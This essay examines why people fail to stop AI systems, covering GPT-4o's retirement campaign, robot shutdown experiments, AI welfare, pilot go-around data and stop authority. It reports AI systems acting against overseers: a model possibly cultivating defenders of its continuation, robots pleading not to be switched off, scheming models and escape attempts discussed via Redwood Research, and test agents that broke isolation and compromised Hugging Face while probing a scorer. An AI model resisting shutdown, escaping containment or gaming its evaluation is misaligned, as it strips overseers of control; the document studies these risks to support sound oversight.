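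According to VentureBeat, a commentator named Terre saw the campaign itself as a warning sign, claiming that GPT-4o had become so good at catering to people's preferences that it had shaped them to resist its retirement. Formal work on shutdown addresses the risk that a machine will manipulate people because it gains by staying on. Terre's mechanism doesn't require that incentive, because a model that is repeatedly trained on what users like may acquire defenders without having any goal that concerns shutdown. This is plausible, but the campaign doesn't prove it, since people also protest when companies discontinue products that were never trained on their preferences.

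### Asking people to switch off a robot

GPT-4o's users could only ask OpenAI to keep the model. In robot experiments, participants control the off switch themselves, which is closer to what an overseer does.

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give Me Your Answer Do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) had people play a game with a cat-faced desktop robot and then switch it off while it protested. The researchers varied how intelligent and how agreeable the robot appeared. People hesitated about three times as long before switching off the intelligent, agreeable version as they did with the unintelligent, disagreeable one.

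Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) added the comparison this design lacked, between a robot that objects and one that stays silent. In *Do a Robot's Social Skills and Its Objection Discourage Interactants from Switching the Robot Off?*, 85 people did tasks with a small humanoid robot, which behaved either sociably or like a plain machine. The experimenters then told them they could switch it off if they liked. The robot begged 43 of them not to and said it was afraid of the dark. Thirteen of the 43 left it on, and the other 30 took about twice as long to switch it off as the people whose robot had said nothing.

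Thirteen participants refused to switch the robot off, but with so few people in the study, this 30% refusal rate is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 45%. More importantly, the robot's request was harmless, and participants were free to grant it. An overseer who knows that a system is altering drug doses has a much stronger reason to switch it off. But she may have worked with it for a year, while these participants had known their robot for only a few minutes.

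Horstmann and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that people hesitated longest when a robot that had behaved like a plain machine suddenly begged. They suggest that the emotional plea clashed with the impression people had already formed. If that is right, an organisation can't protect its overseers from such pleas just by giving an AI system a dull personality. It should also make sure they can stop the system without conversing with it.

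A chatbot has no body or face, but it can plead as fluently as any robot. To find out whether pleading would affect a real shutdown, researchers would have to make people responsible for stopping a system, give them clear evidence that it was causing harm, and vary whether it objected.

### Does using an AI system create attachment?

In *Affective Preconditions for AI Safety*, Kim goes further than these experiments, arguing that repeated use of an AI system creates attachment, which makes people less able to tolerate the system's absence and so less able to keep it off. If Kim is right, just doing their jobs would cause overseers to lose their readiness to stop a system.

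Kim supported this with two sets of survey data that Kasturiratna and Hartanto had collected to develop a questionnaire on attachment to AI. The questionnaire measures emotional closeness, the use of AI in place of other people ("social substitution"), and the belief that AI deserves moral regard. One sample was 301 American adults and the other was 234 university students in Singapore.

Kim wrote that the American survey showed use coming before closeness, but a survey that questions each person once can't show that. If people who talk to a chatbot a lot also feel close to it, frequent use may have made them feel close, or feeling close may have made them use it more. A third factor, such as anxiety about being abandoned, could have caused both. All three would produce the same survey answers.

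The students answered twice, so it is possible to test whether one measure predicts a later change in another. In Kim's original analysis, students who scored higher on social substitution the first time tended to feel closer to AI the second time, even after adjusting for their initial closeness (a standardised effect of 0.249). There was no significant effect in the other direction.

In August 2026 Kim published a correction to this analysis in *Behaviour authors emotion*. The two surveys had been one week apart, not two to four. When Kim used a statistical model that allows for measurement error in the individual questions, the effect shrank to 0.127 and was no longer statistically significant. Kim also dropped an earlier finding that the effect was stronger in people who saw AI as humanlike, and concluded that the evidence "does not establish that behaviour precedes emotion, nor the reverse".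 The correction removes the main support for the claim that using AI makes people attached to it.

Even the original result would not have fully supported Kim's argument, because social substitution is one of the questionnaire's three components of attachment and doesn't measure hours of use. The students' data could at most have shown one part of attachment developing before another.

There is better evidence that some kinds of use increase attachment. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* followed 149 people for five weeks. Researchers encouraged 89 of them to use a commercial AI tool for social and emotional conversations, while the other 60 carried on as usual. The study reports significant increases in perceived attachment. But the 89 were using AI for the purpose most likely to produce a bond. A pharmacist who reads lists of proposed orders may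 come to rely on the agent without becoming fond of it.

The evidence that attachment makes people fail to stop a system is weaker still. Nobody in Kim's two samples had to switch anything off, and Naito, Lai and Wu studied customers who had no power to keep GPT-4o running. A person can dread switching a system off and still do it promptly, so questionnaires about feelings don't measure failures to act. To test the link, researchers would have to give attached and unattached overseers the same evidence of danger and record who stopped the system late or not at all.

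Overseers may be more or less vulnerable to attachment than ordinary users. Their training, their duty and their ability to see the harm should help protect them. But they may also spend more time with the system than anyone else, and some will have helped to build it. It is reasonable for anyone setting up oversight today to guard against attachment where that takes little effort. But it is not yet as well established a cause of failure as inattention, which experiments have measured directly.

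### When reluctance is a reason

Treating every reluctance to switch off an AI system as a bias assumes that the system has no interests that count morally. Philosophers dispute this assumption, though many people make it. If a system can suffer or has preferences that matter, then someone who hesitates to end its operation is responding to a real harm.

In *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?*, Long, Sebo and Sims (2025) point out that safety research constrains AI systems, deceives them in tests, watches them constantly, alters them and shuts them down. Anyone who did these things to a human being would need a very strong justification. They conclude that there is a moderately strong tension between AI safety and AI welfare, and recommend looking for measures that serve both where possible and preparing for the conflicts that remain.

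Moral concern for AI systems can conflict with the need to switch them off, but it doesn't make every shutdown wrong. People may restrain someone who is about to hurt others, even though that person's interests matter. Similarly, if a system has interests, people would need more evidence to justify stopping it, but they could still do so. Those interests could also be a reason to stop it, since switching it off might be the kindest thing to do if it were suffering while it ran.

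Goldstein and Robinson propose building systems that don't mind being shut down, or that want to be. This may seem to avoid the conflict, because shutting down such a system would frustrate no preference. But someone who worries about AI welfare can object that it is wrong to shape a being's desires for our convenience, much as it would be wrong to raise a child to welcome mistreatment. This objection depends on whether the system can be wronged, which was uncertain to begin with.

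Attachment to AI and moral concern for it are hard to separate in practice. In the American survey, people who felt emotionally close to AI were also much more inclined to think it deserved moral concern. Their fondness may have influenced their judgement, or they may have found what they took to be evidence as they got to know the system. Neither explanation shows whether they are right. A plea from the system doesn't show this either, because a model that has learned from human writing can produce a convincing plea whether or not it has interests that could be harmed.

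When someone objects to switching off an AI system, it is useful to ask whether they would object just as strongly to switching off a less likeable system of the same design. If they would protect only the likeable one, their objection rests mostly on fondness, but if they would protect both, they have a moral argument that deserves an answer. Someone with no part in running the system should consider that argument before an emergency, because an overseer will probably judge a question in the philosophy of mind badly while wrong doses are going out to hospital wards.

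### Preserving a model

A stop does less harm if it can be undone. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it had released publicly or used extensively internally, for at least as long as the company exists. Before retiring a model, it also interviews the model about its development and use and records any preferences about future models, though it did not promise to act on them. When Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, it kept the model available to paying users. After the model's interview responses included a wish to continue writing, Anthropic later gave it a blog, as 量子位 recounts.

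Preserving a system's weights can also lower the level of risk that justifies stopping it. With a fallback, the hospital group's threshold for stopping its agent was a 5% chance of losing 100. Suppose the decision-maker thinks there is a 10% chance that the system has interests, and that deleting it would do a harm of 50 if it does. That adds an expected harm of 5 and raises the threshold to 10%. If the organisation preserves the weights, and this reduces the possible harm from 50 to 5, the threshold falls to 5.5%.

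These numbers are invented, and there is no agreed method for choosing them, but the direction of the effect is clear. A decision-maker who takes AI welfare seriously can act on much weaker evidence of danger if the stop is reversible, so preservation serves safety as well as welfare. It also gives attached users some hope of seeing the model again, which could make them less desperate but might instead prolong their campaign.

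It is less clear that weights are the right thing to preserve. One user in Lai's study felt that a companion called Rui depended on the model, writing, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Lai also describes research by Jaime Banks on the companion app Soulmate. After it closed, some users tried to recreate their companions on other services, so they evidently identified the companion with its personality and shared history. If they were right, a company could keep a model's weights and still lose the companion by deleting the conversations.

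If a model's interests include continuing to operate, storing it may satisfy them no better than deleting it, unless someone eventually runs it again. Anthropic's promise also lasts only as long as the company exists.

Preserving a model also carries safety risks, since someone can steal stored weights or restart them too soon, as the hospital group restarted its agent. In July 2026 a coalition of GPT-4o supporters, led by an Austrian digital rights group, made a riskier request when it called on OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version. It argued that OpenAI itself had rated the model a low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy. Those ratings don't cover the lawsuits' allegation that the model manipulated vulnerable people over long conversations. Publishing the weights would protect GPT-4o from deletion by making it impossible for anyone to withdraw it again.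 The coalition's fallback demand, a public promise not to delete the weights, would still let OpenAI keep the model off.

### Reducing the effect of attachment

The simplest remedy is to give users notice before retiring a model. Naito recommends staged rollouts and a short period in which the old and new models are both available, so that users can adjust. Neither Naito nor Wu tested whether this works. In Wu's data, posts increased rapidly after OpenAI announced the retirement and peaked around the day it happened, so notice also gives opponents time to organise. Notice is still fair to offer when a company retires a model for ordinary reasons.

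Giving users notice before a shutdown makes much less sense when the system is dangerous. If a system has a 1% chance each day of causing a loss of 100, a 15-day notice period has an expected loss of about 14. In that case, the organisation should stop the system immediately and help its users afterwards. It can explain what happened, let them keep their conversations, and tell them whether the model might return.

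A plan for stopping an AI system should include help for users who are attached to it, because some will badly need it. Fortune (2026) reported that when major Chinese technology companies withdrew companion services to comply with rules that took effect on 15 July 2026, a 24-year-old woman cried for days over an AI boyfriend she never got to say goodbye to. One GPT-4o user, a former family therapist, told the Wall Street Journal that removing the model could lead to suicides. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found that how people experience such an ending depends on how final it seems, what they believe caused it and how humanlike they consider the companion. It proposes endings that direct users towards human relationships and avoid encouraging a new dependence on AI.

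Limits on design act earlier, by preventing some attachments from forming. Developers can adjust how strongly a model seeks a relationship without making it worse in other ways. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of one language model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking, for a four-week randomised trial with 2,028 British adults. In a preliminary study of 297 people, they confirmed that the versions differed in regular steps and that the adjustment did not make the model less coherent.

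Many people value what such limits would remove. Kasturiratna and Hartanto found that people more attached to AI had more positive feelings and greater life satisfaction, although this doesn't show that attachment caused either. Companies also have a reason to resist limits, since OpenAI staff credited GPT-4o with large increases in ChatGPT's daily users. China's rules aim to prevent emotional manipulation, but they took effect after people already had AI companions, and so caused the sudden separations that better design might have avoided.

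An organisation can place stricter limits on its own overseers than a government could reasonably impose on the public. A hospital system that orders medicines doesn't need a name, a voice or the ability to make small talk with the pharmacist. The hospital would lose very little that it needs by removing these features, and the case for removing them doesn't depend on Kim being right.

Another safeguard is to give the decision to someone who doesn't use the system every day. Kim suggests that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could refuse the Pentagon's demands partly because he wasn't involved in the system's daily operation, unlike an analyst whose work and professional identity were tied to it. This is one case, and Amodei also had far more authority than any analyst. But the suggestion is sensible, and an organisation can often follow it without hiring anyone.

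A decision-maker who never uses a system may not understand what it is doing wrong. The hospital group could therefore have the pharmacist present the evidence and the medical director make the decision, with a deadline to prevent delay. This would protect the decision from any feelings the pharmacist had about the agent, but not from the feelings of other people. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in August 2025 because enough of its customers were attached to it, whether or not its executives were.

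## Why people with a working stop do not use it

Perez (2026) reports in *The Law of Stop* that in many past AI incidents, people lacked the legal authority or the technical means to stop the system. But people who have both, and who feel no attachment to the machine, still often let it keep running. Airline pilots are the best-documented example.

### The landing rule that pilots ignore

Airlines set limits in advance on how fast, how high and how far off course an airliner can be as it comes in to land. If the approach is still outside those limits, or "unstable", at a set height, typically 1,000 feet in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather, the pilots must abandon the landing, climb away and try again. Pilots train for this manoeuvre, called a go-around, and need nobody's permission to do it. Yet *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a study for the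 Flight Safety Foundation, reports that only about 3% of unstable approaches end in a go-around.

Newer American figures are similar. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Approach and Landing Go-Around (ALG) Joint Safety Analysis and Implementation Team (JSAIT)* (2022), a joint government and industry analysis of flights from 2015 to 2018, also found 3% compliance, and only 16% for the approaches it classed as egregious. The same organisation's *Improving Pilot Go-Around Decision Making and Outcomes* (2024) put the rates at under 5% and 18%. Compliance varied most between airlines, and a couple of airlines told Blajev and Curtis privately that theirs was close to 100%, so low compliance among pilots is not inevitable.

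Most unstable approaches end in a normal landing, but an accident seems to be roughly eight times as likely after an unstable approach as after a stable one. This estimate combines figures from different sets of flights. Unstable approaches make up about 4% of all approaches, and *Examining Unstable Approaches* (2022), from the airlines' trade association IATA, lists them as a factor in 26% of approach and landing accidents between 2016 and 2020. At Resolute Bay in the Canadian Arctic, a crew continued an unstable approach and 12 people died, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada.

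Going around is also risky. Flight crews reported that about one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's limits. Some pilots who break the rule may therefore be making a reasonable choice, especially on a long, dry runway. This does little to justify continuing the egregious approaches, but pilots continue more than four-fifths of those too.

### What the pilots reported

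The Presage Group, a consultancy, surveyed 2,340 pilots for the Flight Safety Foundation to find out why pilots continue unstable approaches. It asked each pilot to recall a recent unstable approach in detail. If a pilot had both gone around and continued to land within the past five years, the survey randomly assigned one of the two events to recall, to keep differences between cautious and bold pilots from affecting the comparison.

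| Average answer (1 = low, 6 = high, unless marked) | Recalled going around | Recalled continuing to land |
|---|---|---|
| The situation was risky or unmanageable | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Able to anticipate a go-around | 4.11 | 3.29 |
| Confident of flying a go-around well | 5.29 | 5.34 |
| Fatigue | 2.75 | 2.92 |
| Company pressure to land (out of 4) | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| Pressure from peers or the profession to land (out of 4) | 1.55 | 1.81 |
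| We should not have made that decision | 1.43 | 4.15 |

The pilots who continued were no less confident in their flying than those who did not, and they reported hardly any pressure from their companies. At the time of the decision, the two groups differed most in how dangerous the approach seemed to them. Many of those who continued later thought they had decided wrongly, so disagreement with the rule was not the whole explanation. But they were also more likely to call its limits unrealistic, and pilots in general thought they could correct their speed and rate of descent as late as 500 feet.

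Hindsight may account for part of the difference in perceived danger, since a pilot who landed safely knows that the approach was survivable. The study randomly assigned which event pilots recalled, not what they had done, so it can't show that underestimating the danger made them continue. The assignment may not have produced comparable groups either. The group that recalled continuing was more than twice as large as the other, and 14% of its members flew from bases in Asia, compared with 27% of the other group. Presage also helps airlines redesign their procedures, which gives it an interest in finding psychological causes.

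Managers knew little about the problem. Of the 128 who completed a second survey, 54 estimated how often their airline's pilots complied with the go-around rule, and their estimates averaged 34%. Many airlines had set their flight-data software to report an approach only if it broke more than one limit, although breaking one is enough to require a go-around. Blajev and Curtis ask why pilots should worry about approaches their managers don't want to hear about.

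### Why people carry on

A pilot on an unstable approach has almost finished the flight and can continue without making a new decision. Going around means giving up the landing and starting a manoeuvre that pilots rarely fly outside training. Pilots call the urge to continue "press-on-itis", and a Flight Safety Foundation task force identified it in 42% of 76 accidents and serious incidents. A pilot can keep expecting to fix the problem a little lower down until the aircraft is on the runway. Someone in charge of an AI system can likewise keep putting off a stop to wait for one more test result.

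A warning sign looks less serious each time it appears and nothing goes wrong. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this the normalisation of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, but the shuttles returned safely, and engineers and managers gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters recommended waiting for warmer weather, because cold stiffened the seals. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the company's managers then overruled the engineers. In Vaughan's account, people mostly followed the rules of their organisation, but the organisation had slowly changed what counted as normal.

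Blajev and Curtis think the same thing has happened to landings. A run of good outcomes is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. If ignoring a certain warning leads to disaster 1% of the time, a person who ignores it 50 times still has about a 60% chance of never seeing a disaster.

Even people who see the danger may stay silent because someone outranks them. Pilots who continued were more likely to say that the authority structure in the cockpit had inhibited them from calling for a go-around. Among those who went around, 56% recalled someone prompting the crew to do it, compared with 13% of those who continued. The prompts may have changed some crews' minds, but crews in worse trouble would also have had more reason to speak up. The Canadian safety board's list of defences against unstable approaches includes empowering first officers, who are second in command, to take control. The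 managers most worried about compliance were more likely to have only the power to make recommendations, and they felt less comfortable raising the issue with their superiors. An AI company's overseers may likewise see a danger clearly but have to persuade someone more senior to act on it.

People may also fail to act when everyone present is free to do so. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt caught and tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later.

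Perez also cites a study of security-camera footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts, which is evidence against the usual explanation that each bystander expects somebody else to help. At Davis, two riders briefly pulled at the man, so they were willing to help but did not use the button. A campaign to tell passengers about the button might help, but a quicker response in one later accident would not prove that it had. That accident might happen at a busier hour, the victim might be easier to see, or a passer-by might know how escalators work. To separate these explanations, a transit authority would need response times from many accidents, ideally at stations with and without the campaign.

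People also tend to judge harm less severely when it results from inaction. In hypothetical vaccination experiments by the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron, many people refused a vaccine that could kill a child, even when the disease was more likely to be fatal. Airlines also seem lenient about inaction. Nearly half the pilots in the Presage survey said their company reprimands people for continuing an unstable approach, but those who had continued one reported little criticism. Only 3% to 7% said their company reprimands pilots for going around, so fear of formal punishment for going around cannot explain why 97% of unstable approaches continue.

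### What the decision-maker stands to lose

The person who stops an AI system usually can't show what would have happened otherwise. If the hospital group's medical director switches off the ordering agent and no patient comes to harm, the staff see that medicines are late and patients are well. Because they would see the same thing if the agent had been harmless, nobody can identify a patient the stop saved, even though everyone knows who ordered it.

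Even well-judged stops will mostly turn out to have been unnecessary. If the medical director always stops the agent at a 10% chance of serious harm, and her estimates are accurate, nine out of ten stops will prevent no serious harm. An organisation that judges her by results will conclude that she overreacts.

A decision-maker may also want more evidence before stopping a system if she bears a larger share of the loss from stopping it than of the harm it might do. With its fallback, the hospital group loses 5 by stopping the agent, so it should stop when the chance of losing 100 exceeds 5%. Suppose the chief operating officer would personally bear 2 of the 5, through her missed target, and 10 of the 100 if a patient were harmed. She gains by stopping only when the chance of harm exceeds 2/10, or 20%. If she would lose another 2 from being blamed for an apparent false alarm, her threshold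 rises to 40%.

Protecting her from blame would bring the threshold back to 20%, still four times what it should be. To bring it down to 5%, the hospital group would have to make her share of the harm as large as her share of the cost, or give the decision to somebody without the quarterly target. The bias can also be toward stopping. An official whom the public blames for disasters, but not for lost benefits, may stop a useful system on weak evidence.

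Incentives are only part of the explanation, because pilots could die in a crash themselves and most of them still continue the landing. Giving a decision-maker a larger stake in the harm will do little if she doesn't believe the harm is likely.

### Would an AI developer withdraw its own model?

The technologist Steve Newman made a similar argument about AI in Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. Newman argued that a shutdown would harm identifiable people, such as shareholders, employees and customers, while its benefit, a smaller risk of some unknown disaster, would be spread over everybody. Altman's dismissal had put in doubt a share sale from which OpenAI's senior employees were about to receive multi-million-dollar payouts.

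Newman also argued that a decision-maker with an all-or-nothing choice can always find a reason to wait. In 2022 NASA left its Artemis I rocket on the launch pad as a storm approached, because moving it indoors would have delayed the mission. By the time the forecast became clear, it was too late to move the rocket. With an AI system, such delays could force whoever happens to be in charge to make the final decision in a rush.

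In most of Newman's examples, people hesitated or gave way. But Microsoft switched off its chatbot Tay 16 hours after releasing it in 2016, because users had manipulated it into posting offensive messages. A week later, Microsoft accidentally turned it back on. Stops that prevented a disaster are harder to find because the disaster never happened, though some of NASA's many postponed launches may be among them. The OpenAI episode is an imperfect comparison because the board never gave a convincing public reason for dismissing Altman. A reader of the essay replied that switching off an AI system would work if the people doing it had an actual reason.

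Developers might keep using an AI system even after catching it trying to escape. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed a "catch-then-shut-down plan", under which a developer that catches its models trying to escape stops using them. Redwood's *Catching AIs red-handed* considers it plausible that developers would adopt this policy. But Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood, questioned in 2024 whether catching an escape attempt would persuade developers to slow down or withdraw a model. A single attempt may have an innocent explanation, and a company that withdraws a valuable model loses customers to its rivals. Redwood's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* therefore considers what to do if developers knowingly deploy scheming models, which secretly work against them. It adds that such a developer might at least put a much larger share of its resources into reducing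 the risk.

In September 2026, OpenAI paused training after a research model reached the internet and, according to TechSpot, ruled out resuming that model's run. This is some evidence against the more pessimistic view, but no customers depended on the model, and lawmakers were already calling for a slowdown. Although ending a training run is expensive, withdrawing a product that millions of people use would be a much harder test.

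Developers were more reluctant when a stop affected their products. Anthropic complied with the US government order that led it to withdraw two models in June, but disputed the evidence. It argued that the demonstrated way around its safeguards was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but under protest. The companies may have been right, but a company that loses most from a stop has reason to raise such objections whether or not they are right. The government, which lost much less, disclosed no specific national-security finding.

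In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another broke out of a test, and 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, so OpenAI never had to decide whether to end it. Investigators from METR and Redwood found that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. That motive is less alarming than a plot against the developer, but it did not make the agents any less capable of breaking into another company. A developer that wanted to keep such a model in use could cite the apparent motive and say much less about the agents' abilities.

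None of these cases involved a developer that caught a popular, released model trying to escape and was free to choose whether to withdraw it, so Shlegeris's doubt remains untested where it matters most. The cases fit the view that developers stop a model more readily when it has few users and outsiders are watching.

### What might make people stop

A trigger is evidence that people agree in advance is enough to justify a stop. Agreeing early lets them argue calmly, before anyone has a deadline or a rocket on the launch pad. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes a trigger for AI developers, who would pause if evaluations found that a model had sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But pilots usually ignore their numerical triggers, which are far clearer than "sufficiently dangerous", so a written trigger is evidently not enough to make people stop.

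People may take a trigger more seriously if it mostly catches real danger. Blajev and Curtis recommended dropping limits that catch very low-risk approaches, since these can push pilots into a riskier go-around. Air Canada tried something similar by separating a goal from a hard limit. Its pilots still aim to be stable at 500 feet, but they have until 200 feet to correct the approach before they must go around. Air Canada's *Stabilized Approach, Landing and Go-Around (SALGA)* reports that the rate of unstable approaches continued to landing fell from 1.10 in 2019 to 0.36. The slides list a 74% reduction, but the two rates work out to 67%. Part of the drop may reflect the lower limit, because an approach that becomes stable at 300 feet no longer breaks the rule. An AI company could copy the arrangement with a warning level, at which staff have a fixed time to correct the fault, and a limit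 at which the system is switched off.

Making a stop the default shifts the burden of proof to those who want to continue. Before the Challenger launch, the engineers felt they had to prove the shuttle would fail, which they could not do with the data they had. Under the opposite rule, the managers would have had to show the seals would work in the cold. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts, staff are likewise expected to pause unless they can show that the alert is false. Such a default will cause more needless stops. At the hospital group, with its 5% threshold, the default would be worthwhile if more than one alert in 20 were real.

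At Porter Airlines, a Canadian carrier, the pilot monitoring an approach used to either call "go around" at 500 feet, to abandon the landing, or say nothing, which meant continuing. That pilot now has to say "stable" or name the problem at 500 feet and again at 100 feet. This prompts the crew to consider a go-around, and it lets a junior pilot raise a problem as part of a required call rather than as a challenge. Overseers of an AI system could likewise report at fixed times whether it is within its limits, and a missed report would count as a reason to stop it.

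Porter also promised not to penalise pilots for going around. Gronlund reports in *Reporting and Analyzing Data Equals Positive Safety Outcomes* that go-arounds rose from 0.75 to 1.73 per 1,000 flights after both changes. There was no comparison group, and because the airline made the changes together, nobody can tell which one worked. The rise also doesn't necessarily mean better compliance, since some go-arounds may have been unnecessary.

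A promise not to punish false alarms probably achieves little by itself, given how few pilots say their airline reprimands them for aborting a landing. Such a promise may matter more at an AI company, where a single needless stop could cost millions and the person who ordered it might lose a promotion even without a reprimand. The company could protect that person by having someone outside the product team review each stop, using only the evidence available at the time of the stop.

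Practice has to cover the decision as well as the procedure. The pilots who continued were just as confident of flying a go-around as those who flew one, so more practice at the controls would not address the main difference between them. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team recommends training with realistic scenarios. A useful rehearsal at an AI company would include ambiguous evidence, an impatient customer and a senior manager who wants to wait another hour. Second Thoughts also proposes giving the decision to an independent body, much like the range safety officer, who can destroy a rocket that goes off course and doesn't have to answer for the launch schedule.

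If an organisation can begin with only one of these remedies, the most promising is to make stopping the default and require reports. This helps with the two problems that the pilot survey showed most clearly, a weak sense of danger and the ease of carrying on, although the evidence for it comes from one airline's before-and-after figures. Whichever remedy it chooses, the organisation should record each time a trigger was met and the system kept running, and ask the people involved why, without punishing them. Otherwise its managers may believe, as the airlines' managers did, that people follow the rule ten times as often as they do.

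## Who may order a stop and how it is carried out

Airline pilots need nobody's permission to abandon a landing. Few people who work with AI systems have such a clear right to stop one, and some who have the right lack the means. Perez, a law professor, argues that a stop is an institutional practice as well as a piece of engineering, and that it depends on the answers to four questions:

- What can people stop, how quickly, and with what side effects?
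- Who may stop it?
- What evidence is enough to justify a stop?
- Whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence?

An escalator is simple to stop because anyone can see when a rider is trapped and anyone may press the button, which halts the whole machine at once. A refinery is harder to stop. An abrupt halt can release the heat and pressure that the running process holds in check, so trained operators shut it down in a set order. On a railway, stopping one train endangers the next unless somebody warns its driver. An AI agent can pose all these difficulties together. Several companies may each control part of it, its unfinished tasks may continue without it, and it may work against the people trying to stop it.

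The hospital group's medical director could tell the IT desk to disable the ordering agent, and the desk could do so within a minute. But nobody had settled what evidence justified a stop or whose knowledge counted. The pharmacist's finding decided the matter on Tuesday, but by Friday the department heads' complaints mattered more.

### How often people have stopped harmful AI systems

Perez searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, for cases in which an AI system was stopped. Of 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026, Perez used 80 to develop the coding rules and set aside another 187 in which AI was only incidental. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or 80%.

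A stop was possible in principle in all 972 of those incidents. In 340, a stop was available but nobody used it. Legal authority was missing in 506, and technology was missing in the other 126.

The pattern changes with the system's autonomy. The table combines several of Perez's figures. "Agentic" systems here are those that pursued a goal over several steps with little supervision, including self-driving cars.

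| | Not agentic | Assisting a human decision | Agentic | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 155 | 48 | 38 | 241 |
| Stop available but unused | 190 | 103 | 47 | 340 |
| Legal authority missing | 467 | 34 | 5 | 506 |
| Technology missing | 71 | 25 | 30 | 126 |
| Total | 883 | 210 | 120 | 1,213 |

In 47 of the 82 agentic incidents that nobody stopped, a stop was available. Better controls would not have helped in those cases unless people had also been readier to use them. In the other 35, something needed for a stop was missing, and in 30 of those it was the technology. These numbers are weak evidence about software agents, because only six of the 30 technical gaps involved them, while 23 involved vehicles or robots.

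Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, first coded the incidents. Each read up to eight reports on every incident and applied the same written rules without seeing the other's answers. Their answers matched on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60%. Perez settled the disagreements, partly by fixed rules and partly by personal judgement. Perez then rechecked 24 cases, most of them difficult, in which the models had agreed, and found that five needed correcting.

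An unused stop is especially hard to distinguish from a missing one. If a company could have switched off its own system but no law obliged it to, one coder might record an available stop and another a gap in legal authority. The models disagreed in this way on 273 of the 972 incidents. Where no other rule applied, Perez counted the stop as available, so the figure of 340 may be too high.

The large number of legal gaps also depends on a coding rule. Perez treated harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap because the main thing missing was a duty to take the content down. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. Someone who thinks the real obstacle is the lack of reliable screening could code those cases as technical, which would lower the legal share from 80% to 41%. This rule hardly affects the finding about agentic systems.

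It was not always clear what counted as a stop either. In 2016 a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall in Silicon Valley and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez did not count this as a stop because the harm was already complete. Yet Perez did count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian.

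The database probably under-represents successful stops, because people report harms far more often than harms that someone prevented. The 80% figure is therefore not the chance that a dangerous AI system will go unstopped. The study is better evidence of what was missing when harm occurred than of how often it occurs.

### Giving authority to the person who sees the danger

The person who notices a danger often has to persuade somebody else to act. In American workplaces, federal law assigns the emergency shutdown of a hazardous process to "qualified operators". Other employees who see the danger have only the right to refuse work that they reasonably believe would kill or seriously injure them, and their refusal does not shut down the process.

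After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California changed its rules on shutdowns at oil refineries. Since October 2017, employers have had to let any employee recommend a partial or complete shutdown because of a process safety hazard, and let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. The rule gives some authority both to people who know that something is wrong and to those who know how to stop the plant safely. It also lets someone on shift make the decision without first reaching an executive.

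Perez gives no figures on whether refineries have become safer under the rule. A right to recommend also does little if managers can ignore it, and rules about authority don't help people who misread the evidence. At a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms warned the control room of high pressure. Staff attributed the pressure to a familiar, long-standing fault, and a release of toxic gas killed four workers.

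An organisation that uses AI could adapt the refinery rule by letting more people order stops that are smaller and easier to reverse. In the hospital group, any nurse could block a single order, and the pharmacist on duty could pause the whole agent for two hours. Only the medical director could suspend it for longer. Any staff member could recommend a suspension, and the director would have to reply with reasons within the two hours. If the director could not be found in time, the pause would continue.

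Letting more people order a stop leads to more needless stops. The British train operator Greater Anglia recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. But restricting a stop to prevent misuse can be worse. Washington's transit authority did not publicise its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranks, and it put up prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. A pharmacist, who is identifiable and holds a professional licence, is much less likely than a train passenger to misuse a stop.

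People who raise an alarm also need to know that somebody has received it. When smoke filled a London Underground carriage at Holland Park station in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm. They saw no response and could not open the doors, so about 13 of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. An employee who reports a dangerous AI system and hears nothing may also improvise, for example by unplugging a server that other services depend on.

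### What the law requires

Hardly any law settles these questions. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contained a binding requirement about stopping. The most detailed provisions are in the European Union's AI Act:

- **Article 14(4)(e)** requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to let overseers interrupt them through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system must come to a halt in a safe state.
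- **Article 26(5)** requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to suspend it, and to inform the supplier and the authorities, if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk.
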